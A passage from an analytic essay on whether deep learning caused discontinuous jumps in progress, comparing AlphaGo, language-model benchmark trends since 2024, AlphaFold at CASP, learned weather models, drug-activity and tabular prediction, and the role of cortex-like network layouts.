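AlphaGo was far stronger than any earlier Go program, but Constantin did not count it as a jump. She cited a 2016 argument by the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AlphaGo's strength was less surprising given how much hardware, data and effort DeepMind had put into it. Brundage also plotted AlphaGo's rating against its hardware and found that each doubling of hardware raised the rating by about as much as the previous doubling, or by less.

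DeepMind's ratings make it possible to check this.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 16 processors | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

The 8-GPU version was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs. If one GPU has the computing power of 35 ordinary processors, as in the estimates for training AlexNet, that version had about ten times Crazy Stone's computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go, so computing power would explain about 250 points of the lead, and everything else would explain about 710.

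With one GPU, AlphaGo was only 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone. On the same assumptions, it had about 2.6 times as much computing power, worth about 100 points, which leaves a lead of about 150. AlphaGo's lead after adjusting for hardware was therefore much larger when it had more hardware. Image recognition shows the same pattern, although the 1-GPU version of AlphaGo may have done badly because its searches had to queue for a single chip.

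These figures cover only the computing power used during play. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, roughly 130 times as many chip-days as AlexNet needed. Part of the remaining lead therefore comes from training compute, and part from the 30 million positions from human games that the first network learned from.

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero weakened Brundage's hardware explanation for the hardware used in play but not in training. It learned without human games and played on 4 specialised chips, while the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used 48. Its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version. But the programmers had moved the heaviest computation from play to training, which OpenAI estimated took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

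Go has no equivalent of the SSDF list, which covers decades of chess program results on standard hardware, so any estimate of how many years of progress AlphaGo represents would be little more than a guess. With a 961-point gap, the weaker program is expected to score less than half a percent. Chess programs needed about 17 years to improve by that much at their average rate before 2008.

### Language models since 2024

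Large language models now do all of Constantin's language tasks, so researchers no longer use them to measure progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many newer benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in how fast the best score rose between December 2021 and December 2025. The data contained 149 models, 17 of which set a record. The researchers fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

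The best-fitting date for the change of pace was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, an increase that Epoch AI describes as about 90%. When the researchers refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the middle 90% of estimates put the later pace at 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The estimated date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. A change of pace is therefore well supported, but its size and date are uncertain.

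Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. These are language models trained, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

That is five months after the best-fitting date and slightly outside the 90% range. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, raises the same difficulty about a second measure. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The post puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and points out that several models without this kind of reasoning follow that trend.

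The fitting method may explain part of the gap. If a record jumps in September and then rises faster, two lines that have to meet cannot reproduce the jump, so they fit best if the steeper line starts before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

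Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the record for other models had risen by 6 points a year up to February 2025. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the fitted line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That jump was much smaller than AlexNet's, which was equal to three to six years of progress. The faster pace since then has mattered more, adding about 16 points in two years beyond what the old pace would have added.

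### Does computing power explain the speed-up?

Training compute for leading language models had been growing four- or fivefold a year since 2020, so its overall growth cannot explain why progress sped up in 2024. The computing power used for reasoning is a more likely explanation.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model built from it. It estimated that GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several pairs of models and tests, the central estimate was around ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the total training compute.

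By that measure, reasoning was a large algorithmic improvement. But the models also used more computing power to answer. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, it wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per question, which takes more computation. Epoch AI compared versions of this model with and without the long reasoning, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. If the total gain is a factor of ten, each half is a factor of about 3.2, since the two multiply. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models were built from which.

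Developers also put more computing power into the new reasoning training. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much for this training as o1 had four months earlier, according to Epoch AI's 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale?* Growth that fast was possible only because the starting level was low. The article predicted that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training budgets, perhaps within a year, and that its growth would then fall to the usual fourfold a year. Progress might then slow too. Epoch AI's data show no slowdown in progress up to the record of June 2026, which was slightly above the straight trend line.

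The speed-up was stronger in some fields than in others. Three of the four measures showed it, and these mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have made the greatest effort. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Reasoning models were also barely better than other models at creative writing and at guessing where a photograph was taken.

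The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions the measurement itself. A point on Epoch AI's index has no fixed meaning outside the statistical model behind it, much as the difference between IQs of 85 and 100 need not equal the difference between 115 and 130. Researchers also choose benchmarks with current models in mind. The post argues that the index and METR's measure could both show a false acceleration for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real one than it seems. This objection applies less to the comparison between reasoning models and their direct predecessors, because both were given the same tests.

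### Which of the 2017 negatives still stand

Among the fields in this section, only chess clearly differs from image and speech recognition. Neural networks made the best chess programs stronger, but the gain in Stockfish equaled about a year and a half of progress, and faster hardware and better search had produced a larger jump in 2008.

Go probably never belonged in the same group as chess. AlphaGo's lead was too large to be explained by the hardware it played on, but we can't tell how much of it came from the algorithm, because the rating history is missing and the program was heavily trained. Constantin found translation unclear because of the data she had. On a fixed test, translation had already jumped in 2016 by two to four years' worth of progress, with a computing budget a university could afford.

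Performance on written language had not jumped by 2017, but it did later. The gains depended on pre-training with far more text and computing power than the neural networks in her series had used. They came in several quick steps over about two years, so a forecaster who expected a single leap like AlexNet's would still have been wrong about their form.

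## Protein structure, weather, drug activity and tables of data

Results in chess, Go and language don't show how well deep learning works on problems that people have no natural ability to solve. Four such problems are predicting protein structure, weather, drug activity and the missing column of a table. None has a known counterpart in the senses, since nobody can, for example, see a protein's shape from its chemical formula. Researchers already had well-developed methods for all four before deep learning.

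### The protein structure contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers.

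The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A random model gets 20 to 30, and one with the right overall fold gets about 50. Above about 90, the remaining differences are no larger than the errors in the measured structure.

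Much of the progress before 2018 came from comparing related proteins. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When one amino acid mutates, a second mutation elsewhere in the chain can restore the fit between the two amino acids, so positions that change together over evolution probably touch in the folded shape. Programs line up the related sequences, look for such pairs, and use the predicted contacts to build a structure.

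Correlations also arise between positions that don't touch. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C tend to change together too. Older programs examined one pair at a time and mistook A and C for a contact, while newer statistical models consider all the pairs at once. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that precision, the share of a program's most confident predictions that are real contacts, had stayed at slightly over 20% for many years. The new statistical models raised it to 47% in 2016, and deep networks raised it to 70% in 2018.

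The table shows the best results on proteins with no known relative of similar structure, which are the hardest.

| Year | Precision of predicted contacts | Structure score (GDT_TS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | slightly over 20% | – |
| 2016 | 47% | about 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | about 58 |
| 2020 | – | about 85 |

The structure scores for 2016 and 2018 are approximate and come from a personal blog post, automatic-ally (2018), *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*. The 2020 score comes from the organisers' trend line for the best model of each protein from any group. On that measure, the 2018 score was slightly above 60.

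### The steps of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018, with AlphaFold. For every pair of amino acids, its network estimated the probability of each possible distance between them. The program combined these estimates into a score for any possible shape, then adjusted the shape until the score stopped improving.

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed that year, called the gain "roughly two CASPs in one", or more precisely 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold made 3.6 years of progress in two. The second-best group improved almost exactly as much as expected from the recent trend.

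This estimate depends on the baseline even more than AlexNet's does. AlQuraishi also writes that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's, and by that standard AlphaFold wasn't early. But before 2012 the record had been flat for roughly ten years. A baseline from 2002 to 2016 contains two average rounds' worth of progress in 14 years. At that rate, AlphaFold's gain would have taken 12.6 years, so it came 10.6 years early and passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

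The 2020 improvement is harder to explain away. AlphaFold2 was a new design, and its median score across all the proteins was 92.4. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in the next edition of *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that about two-thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90, and that only four had a better model from another group. The trend line fell only to about 85 for the hardest proteins.

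The earlier scores allow a rough estimate of how many years early AlphaFold2 came for these hardest proteins. The 2018 gain of 18 points was 1.8 times the average, so earlier rounds gained about ten points each, which puts the 2012 score near 20. A random model scores about that low, so the real score was probably a little higher. From 20 in 2012 to 58 in 2018, the record rose by 6.3 points a year. At that pace, the next 27 points would have taken 4.3 years rather than the two they took, so AlphaFold2 came 2.3 years early on the raw scale. On a logarithmic scale of error, with error taken as the distance from 100, it came 7.6 years early. The corresponding figures for AlexNet are 2.9 and 4.1 years.

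AlQuraishi's forecast supports the larger figure. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalls that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, which was about right for the next best group, but AlphaFold2's was 1.6 ångströms. He called the 2012 ImageNet advance "incremental" by comparison.

### Databases, computing power and design

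The main databases of protein sequences and structures were open to everyone, so better data can't explain why AlphaFold2 beat its rivals from the same year. The data didn't improve suddenly either. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate. In that year's contest, some groups added sequences from metagenomics, which reads the DNA of all the microbes in a sample of soil or seawater, but the organisers found that these had only a modest effect.

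Still, the method would not have worked without decades of stored data. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* credits the 2020 results to new network designs, massive sequence databases and the growing collection of measured structures. DeepMind had about 170,000 measured structures to train on. DeepMind also adopted a very large metagenomic database that the biologist Martin Steinegger suggested, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

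Computing power helped in two ways. AlphaFold2 trained on about 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks. If that means four weeks, it took about 3,600 chip-days, more than 300 times AlexNet's 11, and each chip was much faster. DeepMind then used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days to predict a single protein, an amount of computing that AlQuraishi found puzzlingly high. A large budget also let the team try and discard many designs. He doubted that the team would have found the simple ideas behind the 2018 program without testing alternatives so quickly.

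He guessed that half of the 2018 improvement came from those ideas and half from careful engineering of the network. If so, he argued, academic groups should catch up soon, and they did. By 2020 several had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level, and even automatic servers, which have 72 hours to answer, roughly equalled it. Once the ideas were public, then, other groups could match the 2018 result without DeepMind's resources.

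The design changed more between 2018 and 2020. Most programs first reduced the related sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of positions changed together. AlphaFold2 worked on the sequences themselves and repeatedly chose which ones to use. This let it detect patterns involving three or more positions and ignore sequences included in the alignment by mistake. Its designers also trained the whole network to predict the final structure, whereas earlier systems had trained one part to predict distances and used a separate program to fold the chain.

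These changes probably account for most of AlphaFold2's lead over groups with the same data, but the contest results can't separate their effect from that of the extra computing power. Thompson and colleagues found a close fit between computing power and protein scores, but this can't separate the two effects either, because it rests on five systems whose designs also differed.

### What later rounds added

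Predictions of single-protein structures had little room left to improve. In their report on the 2022 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2023) found that scores were much like those of 2020. The most successful methods were all built on AlphaFold2. With its standard settings, AlphaFold2 gave the best available result for only about two-thirds of the targets, and the leading groups did better by generating many more candidate structures, which takes more computing power.

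The jump in predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, came in 2022, when the share with a high-quality model rose from less than 10% to more than 60% in one round. DeepMind did not take part that year, but other groups had applied its method to complexes, where the gain in 2020 had been small.

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, poses a similar problem to proteins, and the same organisers have tested it since 2022. That year, older methods based on physics and known structures beat deep learning. Two years later deep learning was still no better, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Both approaches did badly on molecules without a known relative. The organisers think the main reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures,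 though the forces within RNA are also different.

Scores for single proteins barely changed in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 had come out. The CASP assessors for that round reported that the best models had the right overall fold for every target protein. Individual programs still produced some much less accurate models. For 2026, CASP therefore shifted its focus to problems on which deep learning still fails, such as antibodies bound to their targets (CASP, 2026). In the CASP call for targets, the organisers gave a rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy for the contest if AlphaFold3 models it well.

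Mao and Yang (2026) report in Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction contest in 2026, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system ran several prediction programs side by side and selected the best structure. Xinhua gives only ranks, so readers can't tell from the article whether accuracy on the difficult targets has improved.

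### Weather forecasts

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each box over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet reported in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that forecasts from these models had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

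The weather forecasting record is a better baseline than ImageNet's two contests because it covers several decades and the forecasting centres score their forecasts every day against the observed weather.

Learned models predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state, using patterns in past weather instead of physical equations. The early ones were much less accurate than the physical models. In February 2022 the chip company Nvidia presented FourCastNet, and that November the Chinese company Huawei presented Pangu-Weather. Huawei's team compared both with the main model of ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, on a standard measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up. For forecasts five days ahead, FourCastNet's typical error was 462.5 units, ECMWF's 333.7 and Pangu-Weather's 296.7.

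Pangu-Weather's error was therefore 11% lower than ECMWF's. The team also found that it could forecast most quantities 10 to 15 hours further ahead with the same accuracy. If forecast range grows by one day per decade, that is four to six years of progress. Both models forecast the same days, so there is no elapsed time to subtract. The jump is about as large as AlexNet's, and the baseline is much more reliable.

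Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later and beat the same ECMWF model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and forecast time. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, or roughly 900 chip-days. Once trained, GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while a physical model runs on a supercomputer.

The error measure makes these models look somewhat better than they are. Suppose a storm will bring 10 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability. A program that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, an average of 100. A program that predicts 5 millimetres for both towns always scores 50, although that outcome never happens. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to blur their forecasts in this way, especially several days ahead.

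Forecasters deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) produces ensembles of sharp forecasts and beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 comparisons. Blurring can't be the main reason for the learned models' lead, since an ensemble of blurred forecasts would understate the range of possible weather and score worse as a result.

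The results have also held up outside research papers. ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, as an official service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. It reported improvements of up to 20% over its physical models, for example in forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones. It still runs the physical models, which use a much finer grid. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physical model was still better than learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which by definition are outside the range of the training data.

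Learned weather models depend on physical models for their data. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of past weather. Measurements from stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, which ECMWF fills by running a physical model and repeatedly correcting it to fit the measurements. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each trained on 39 years of this record. Their forecasts usually start from a similar reconstruction of the current weather.

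The learned models still make better forecasts than the physical models that helped to produce their training data. But this improvement is not due to deep learning alone, because the complete global record they learned from would not exist without half a century of work on physical models.

### Drug activity

Drug companies test large numbers of molecules to see, for example, how strongly each one blocks a certain enzyme. A program that predicts the result from a molecule's structure saves the company from making and testing the weaker candidates. The drug company Merck ran a public competition on this problem that ended in the autumn of 2012, within weeks of the ImageNet contest. The winning team included members of the Toronto group that built AlexNet.

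Merck supplied 15 sets of results, each covering about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. It scored entries by R², the share of the variation in the test results that the predictions account for. Merck's usual method was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. The random forest had an average R² of 0.42, and the winning entry had 0.49.

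In *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationships* (2015), Ma, Sheridan and colleagues at Merck wrote that in ten years they had seldom seen a method consistently beat random forests by such a margin. But the gain explained only 12% of the variation that random forests had left unexplained, and part of it came from combining deep networks with other methods.

Ma and colleagues then tested deep networks alone. They trained on older molecules and tested on newer ones, as a chemist would have to, and used the same settings for every task. On 15 further data sets not used to choose those settings, the networks had an average R² of 0.411, against 0.361 for random forests. The networks did better on 13 of the 15 and, overall, left 8% less variation unexplained.

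Because performance had barely improved in earlier years, the years-equivalent formula would give a large and meaningless number, as it does for object detection, but the practical gain was modest. The networks also used the same hand-designed features as the random forests, such as the number of times a nitrogen atom occurs four bonds away from an oxygen atom, whereas AlexNet had replaced both the features and the classifier.

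In 2014, deep networks from a group in Linz won Tox21, a US government contest on predicting toxicity. Progress since then has been hard to demonstrate. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) evaluated old and new methods on the original test, and the 2014 winner and a network from 2017 still ranked among the best.

The change was clearer in a related problem, predicting where and how a molecule attaches to a protein. Older methods beat deep learning in the 2022 CASP round, but in 2024 deep learning was substantially better, both at placing the molecule and at judging how tightly it binds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that the test was relatively easy, because drug companies had supplied molecules for well-studied proteins. The results also often fell short of experimental accuracy.

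### Tables of data

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. The task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Random forests and boosted trees have been the standard tools for years. In boosting, a program builds one small decision tree, then a second to correct the first one's errors, and so on for hundreds of trees.

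In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with deep networks on 45 tables from many fields, mostly with about 10,000 rows. They used 20,000 hours of computing to find good settings for each method, which removed a common source of bias, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The tree-based models still performed better, and they were much faster. Ten years after AlexNet, deep learning had produced no jump on tabular data, apparently because trees cope better with irregular patterns and useless columns.

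The first strong challenge came from TabPFN, a network that Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025). They trained it on about 130 million artificial tables that a computer had generated from random rules, which in effect taught it to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar table. Given a real table with some answers missing, it uses the complete rows to fill in the gaps in one step, without adjusting its weights.

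Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight GPUs, or 112 chip-days, about ten times AlexNet's total. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. On a scale where the worst method on each table scores 0 and the best scores 1, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, and the best boosted trees averaged 0.752. This scale exaggerates small differences, because the best method scores 1 even if it wins narrowly.

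TabPFN's designers chose those tests. *TabArena* (2025), by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, is a more independent benchmark, although some of its maintainers work on competing tools. It uses only 51 of the 1,053 published tables examined, because the rest had faults such as duplicates or unrealistic tasks. *TabArena* found that networks like TabPFN did best on small tables. On larger ones, ordinary deep networks had caught up with boosted trees when they had plenty of time and combined several versions of the same model.

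In November 2025 Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released version 2.5 for tables of up to 50,000 rows. It reported that the network ranked first among single methods on the TabArena benchmark, well ahead of tuned trees, and matched a combination of many models built in four hours. On small and medium-sized tables, the default version beat default boosted trees every time.

Deep learning has therefore overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. For tables with hundreds of thousands of rows or more, boosted trees remain a strong choice and take little compute to run. Nobody can say how many years early TabPFN was, because the older comparisons used different tables and TabArena began only in 2025.

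### The four fields compared

| Field | Size of the step | Data | Computing power for training | Did it break the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, 2018 | 1.8 average rounds; 0 to 11 years early, depending on the baseline | Public structures and sequence databases | Not comparable | Doubtful |
| Protein structure, 2020 | 2 years early (raw) or 8 (logarithmic) | About 170,000 structures, very large sequence databases | About 3,600 chip-days | Yes |
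| Weather, 2022 | 10–15 hours of extra forecast range, or 4 to 6 years | 39 years of global records made with physical models | About 900 chip-days (GraphCast) | Yes |
| Drug activity, 2012 | R² from 0.42 to 0.49 | 15 sets of 2,000 to 50,000 molecules | Modest; GPUs made it practical | Slightly, after a flat decade |
| Tables, up to 2022 | None; trees ahead | 45 tables, mostly about 10,000 rows | 20,000 hours of tuning per method | No |
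| Tables, 2025 | Clear lead on small and medium-sized tables | 130 million artificial tables | 112 chip-days | Probably, but the record is too short |

Deep learning has now produced jumps outside perception, although in 2017 it was reasonable to conclude from the evidence that it had not. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both broke long, well-documented trends, on some scales by at least as much as image recognition did. The protein networks of 2018 were convolutional and treated the table of contacts like a photograph, so their success could be seen as an extension of image recognition, but AlphaFold2 made the larger step with a different kind of network.

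The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Image and speech recognition jumped first, using data and hardware that university and company laboratories already had in 2012. The Merck contest took place in the same months and involved some of the same researchers, but it brought a much smaller improvement. Jumps in the other fields had to wait for new designs and, for tables, a way to generate training data.

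Whether a field involves perception can't explain why deep learning produced a jump in some fields and not in others. Deep learning transformed the prediction of protein structure but has so far done little for RNA structure, even though both are equally remote from anything people see or hear and the same groups tried similar networks on both.

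## Did copying the brain's sensory cortex make the difference?

Deep learning later succeeded in other fields, but images and speech could still have gained for a reason specific to them. Constantin guessed that convolutional networks do well on images and speech because the networks imitate the brain's sensory cortex. She added that if animals learn movements by something like Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Atari programs, deep learning should also do especially well at arcade games and robotics. Her guess about images and speech is easier to test, because researchers have trained networks on both with and without the cortex-like layout.

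### The case for the template

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge or bar at a certain angle appeared in a certain place. Complex cells also responded to a certain angle, but kept firing when the edge moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring positions.

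In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a neural network that recognised handwritten characters. Its layers of simple units alternated with layers of complex units, and simple units of the same kind used the same weights at every position. LeCun's networks of the late 1980s kept the small shared filters but learned all their weights from labelled examples.

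In a modern convolutional network, the filters correspond to simple cells and pooling corresponds to complex cells. For example, the edge filter described earlier turns the brightness values 2, 2, 2, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 7, 0. If pooling keeps the larger number of each pair, the result is 0, 7. Moving the edge one pixel to the right changes the filter's output to 0, 0, 0, 7, but the pooled result is still 0, 7.

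The argument became stronger soon after AlexNet, when Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images in much the same way as the monkeys' neurons. A network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity.

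The order of processing in the network's layers also matched the brain's. According to *Monkey upload*, a paper on training networks with brain recordings, the later layers best predicted activity in IT, and the middle layers best predicted activity in V4, an earlier visual area. In 2018, Alexander Kell and colleagues found a similar match in hearing. They trained a network to recognise words and musical genres, and its layers predicted the responses of people's auditory cortex to everyday sounds.

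If deep learning succeeded because it copied the layout of the sensory cortex, it should help less in fields with no such brain structure to copy. AlphaFold and language models are evidence against this, since neither imitates a known part of the brain. But those successes came later and used far more computing power, so the layout could still have caused the jumps of 2011 and 2012.

### The layout came decades before the jump

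The neocognitron was 32 years old in 2012, and Constantin's figures show that convolutional networks were already the best programs on MNIST, the handwritten-digit test, in 1998. The layout alone therefore did not produce the jump on ImageNet.

Copying the cortex's layout may still have been necessary. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. The layer applies each filter at 55 by 55 positions, producing 290,400 outputs. The next table shows how many weights it would need to produce the same number of outputs without parts of the layout.

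| Version of AlexNet's first layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every output connected to the whole image | 44 billion |
| Every output connected to a small patch, with its own weights | 105 million |
| Small patches and shared weights (the actual design) | 34,848 |

The fully connected version would need 44 billion multiplications per photograph, about 58 times as many as all of AlexNet. It would also be far too large for the memory of a 2012 graphics chip. A team without the layout would have had to use a much smaller layer or much smaller photographs. Image recognition therefore probably needed both the old layout and the new computing power.

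AlexNet also had one part that its designers compared directly to real neurons. The rule that made neighbouring filters compete imitated lateral inhibition, in which active neurons often suppress their neighbours. The rule helped AlexNet a little, but two years later it did not improve results in VGG, a deeper network, and VGG's designers left it out of nearly all their networks.

### Speech networks without the layout

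The Microsoft speech network of 2011 cut errors by a third without small filters or pooling. Each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. One of Constantin's two clear jumps therefore happened without the cortex-like layout that was supposed to explain it.

In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), Maas, Qi and colleagues tested whether the layout would have helped. They trained three kinds of network on the same 300 hours of Switchboard calls. Every network had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and about 36 million weights. The convolutional networks used shared filters in their first layer, followed by pooling. The locally connected networks also processed small patches of the input, but learned separate filters for each position.

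They also tried two kinds of input. One listed the sound energy in 40 frequency bands, in order of frequency. The other had been transformed to correct for the speaker's voice, which left its numbers out of frequency order. The table gives word error rates for both parts of Hub5'00 combined.

| System | Frequency bands | Speaker-adapted input |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | – | 29.0% |
| Standard network | 24.1% | 21.2% |
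| Locally connected network | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Convolutional network | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| Convolutional network, scrambled input | 24.7% | 22.4% |

The convolutional layout lowered the error rate by 1.8 points when the input was frequency bands, but raised it by 0.8 points when the input was speaker-adapted. The standard network with speaker-adapted input had the lowest error rate of all. It made 27% fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures, so most of deep learning's advantage in speech did not depend on copying the visual cortex.

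In the scrambled version, Maas and colleagues shuffled the input numbers across time and frequency. This raised the convolutional network's error rate on frequency bands from 22.3% to 24.7%, slightly above the standard network's. The convolutional layout helps only when neighbouring inputs are related.

The locally connected network is also a better imitation of the brain than the convolutional one, because cells in different parts of the cortex can't copy each other's connections. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, calls shared weights a crude approximation of how the cortex is arranged. On frequency bands, the total gain was small, at 1.8 points. Local connections and pooling brought 1.3 of those points and weight sharing the other 0.5, so most of the gain came from the more realistic parts of the template.

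As in the Microsoft experiment, depth had a much larger effect. When Maas and colleagues trained networks with 36 million weights on 2,100 hours of calls, the error rate was 25.8% with one hidden layer and 20.6% with five.

Depth could also count as copied from the cortex, where signals pass through several stages. The cortex explanation would then fit the speech results, but depth alone cannot explain why some fields gained more than others, because deep networks for proteins, text and tables also have many layers.

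Speech systems did borrow something from human hearing. They usually space their frequency bands on the mel scale, which follows how listeners judge pitch. A common formula is:

mel = 2595 × log<sub>10</sub>(1 + frequency in hertz ÷ 700)

Going from 100 to 200 hertz adds 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz adds only 20. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where people hear small differences well, and wide at high ones. Engineers had already used this scale with Gaussian mixtures for years, so it may have made speech recognition easier for both methods, but it can't explain why neural networks overtook Gaussian mixtures.

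### Image networks that drop most of the layout

The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), tests the template on photographs. It cuts a photograph into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch can draw information from any other, even one in the opposite corner of the picture, whereas a convolutional network's first layer can combine only nearby pixels. The transformer has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

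The program keeps some of the old layout, because it processes every patch with the same weights. MLP-Mixer, a Google design from 2021, does this too. It alternates between two simple steps. One mixes the numbers within each patch, and the other mixes corresponding numbers across all patches. It doesn't use attention, the transformer's way of choosing where to draw information from, or the usual overlapping filters.

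Both designs did badly with little data. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, a standard vision transformer got 77.9% of the test photographs right on its first guess, and MLP-Mixer about 76%. Larger transformers did no better, and fell a few points behind convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 14 million photographs, transformers and convolutional networks did about equally well. With 300 million, the best transformer reached 88.55% and MLP-Mixer 87.9%, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network of the time.

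In these experiments the built-in layout stopped helping somewhere between 14 million and 300 million photographs. The crossover point also depends on how researchers train the network. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports a result for a later version of the standard transformer, which has the same design but a better training procedure. It scored 83.1% using only ImageNet's photographs, five points more than the original.

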